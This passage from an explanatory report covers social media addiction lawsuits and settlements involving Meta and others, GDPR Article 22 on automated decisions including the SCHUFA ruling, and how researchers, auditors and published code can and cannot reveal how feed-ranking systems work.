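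None of these results is final. In June the trial judge in Los Angeles refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, are appealing. Meta has said it will also appeal both New Mexico decisions.

Other claims have had mixed results. In November a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). A design argument that succeeds for an injured user may therefore fail for an institution that bears costs indirectly.

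Meta has settled many of the remaining cases. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put its 26 August agreement with state attorneys general at $17.1 billion. *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts the settlements with nearly every state and territory at up to $18 billion and reports that they include changes to Instagram and Facebook. Meta also settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, which left Snap as the only defendant at the end of October.

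### Decisions without a person under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a rule on automated decisions in any industry. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that

- rests solely on automated processing, and
- has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A company may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review it.

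The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this rule broadly in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid the rule by leaving the last step to someone else, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not produced.

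Most of the decisions covered in earlier sections probably still fall outside Article 22. An order for 40 blouses concerns a product and a warehouse, not a person. Zalando's discounts apply to everyone in a country who looks at the item.

A personalised price concerns an individual, but a $2 difference on one purchase is far less serious than being refused a loan. The EU's data protection authorities have said that personalised prices could have a significant effect if they are so high that they effectively exclude someone from a product or service.

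Feeds are the least suited to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers individual automated decisions. Placing one diet video third instead of ninth has almost no effect, even if 500 such placements together do harm. The DSA's duty to assess risk can cover that accumulated effect. The case for applying Article 22 is stronger when a ranking controls access to something important, such as which candidates an employer sees. After the SCHUFA ruling, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision if that person nearly always follows the score.

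The Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders and insurers could then automate more decisions with less legal risk. The definition of a significant effect would stay much the same, so ordinary orders and feeds would be no more likely to fall under the rule. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the amendment before it can take effect.

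### What outsiders can learn from each kind of check

| Check | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | Which signals the system uses and how it combines them | The live model's predictions, and whether the company runs the same code |
| Test accounts and browser extensions | What a feed shows to particular users | Why it showed those items, and what other users see |
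| Researcher access to platform data | What large groups saw and did | The effect of the ranking, unless users were assigned at random |
| Independent audit | Internal records and procedures | Harms that neither the company nor the auditor measures |
| Investigations and lawsuits | Internal research and messages | Companies that nobody has investigated |

Published code can't reproduce a feed without the trained model's parameters. For example, X's published weights include 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. Ignoring all other actions, if the live model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, A's score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If it gives post B chances of 4% and 2%, B's score is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, so B ranks first. With the same code and published weights, a model with different trained parameters might give B only a 1% chance of a reply. B's score would then be 0.07,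 and A would rank first.

An outsider would therefore need the trained parameters, the user's history and the posts available at that moment. Much of this is private data, which a platform can't simply publish. Code is more useful for checking specific claims. For example, an outsider could use it to show that a company still used viewing time after saying it had stopped, provided someone could confirm that the live system ran that code.

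A person affected by a decision may also be unable to understand it from the code. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that the company has to explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data. It could do so by showing how different data would have changed the result, but handing over a complex formula is not enough.

Article 40 provides for **researcher access** to data that are already public on a platform. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study serious risks. Companies have resisted sharing even public data. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to such data, and in October 2025 preliminarily found that TikTok had also given them inadequate access. Internal viewing data could show how many minors saw ten similar videos in a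 row, but not whether the videos made them sadder or sad teenagers sought them out. To find out, researchers would need results from the platform's own A/B tests or permission to run new ones.

Independent auditors can see internal systems that researchers can't. But the platform chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too demanding. To limit this, the DSA forbids fees that depend on the audit's result and bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

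An audit can also miss a problem if it uses the wrong measure. An auditor could confirm that TikTok's dispersion models run every day and that its count of removed videos is correct, and users could still get long runs of videos about sadness. To detect this, the auditor would have to sample what real users saw, in the order they saw it.
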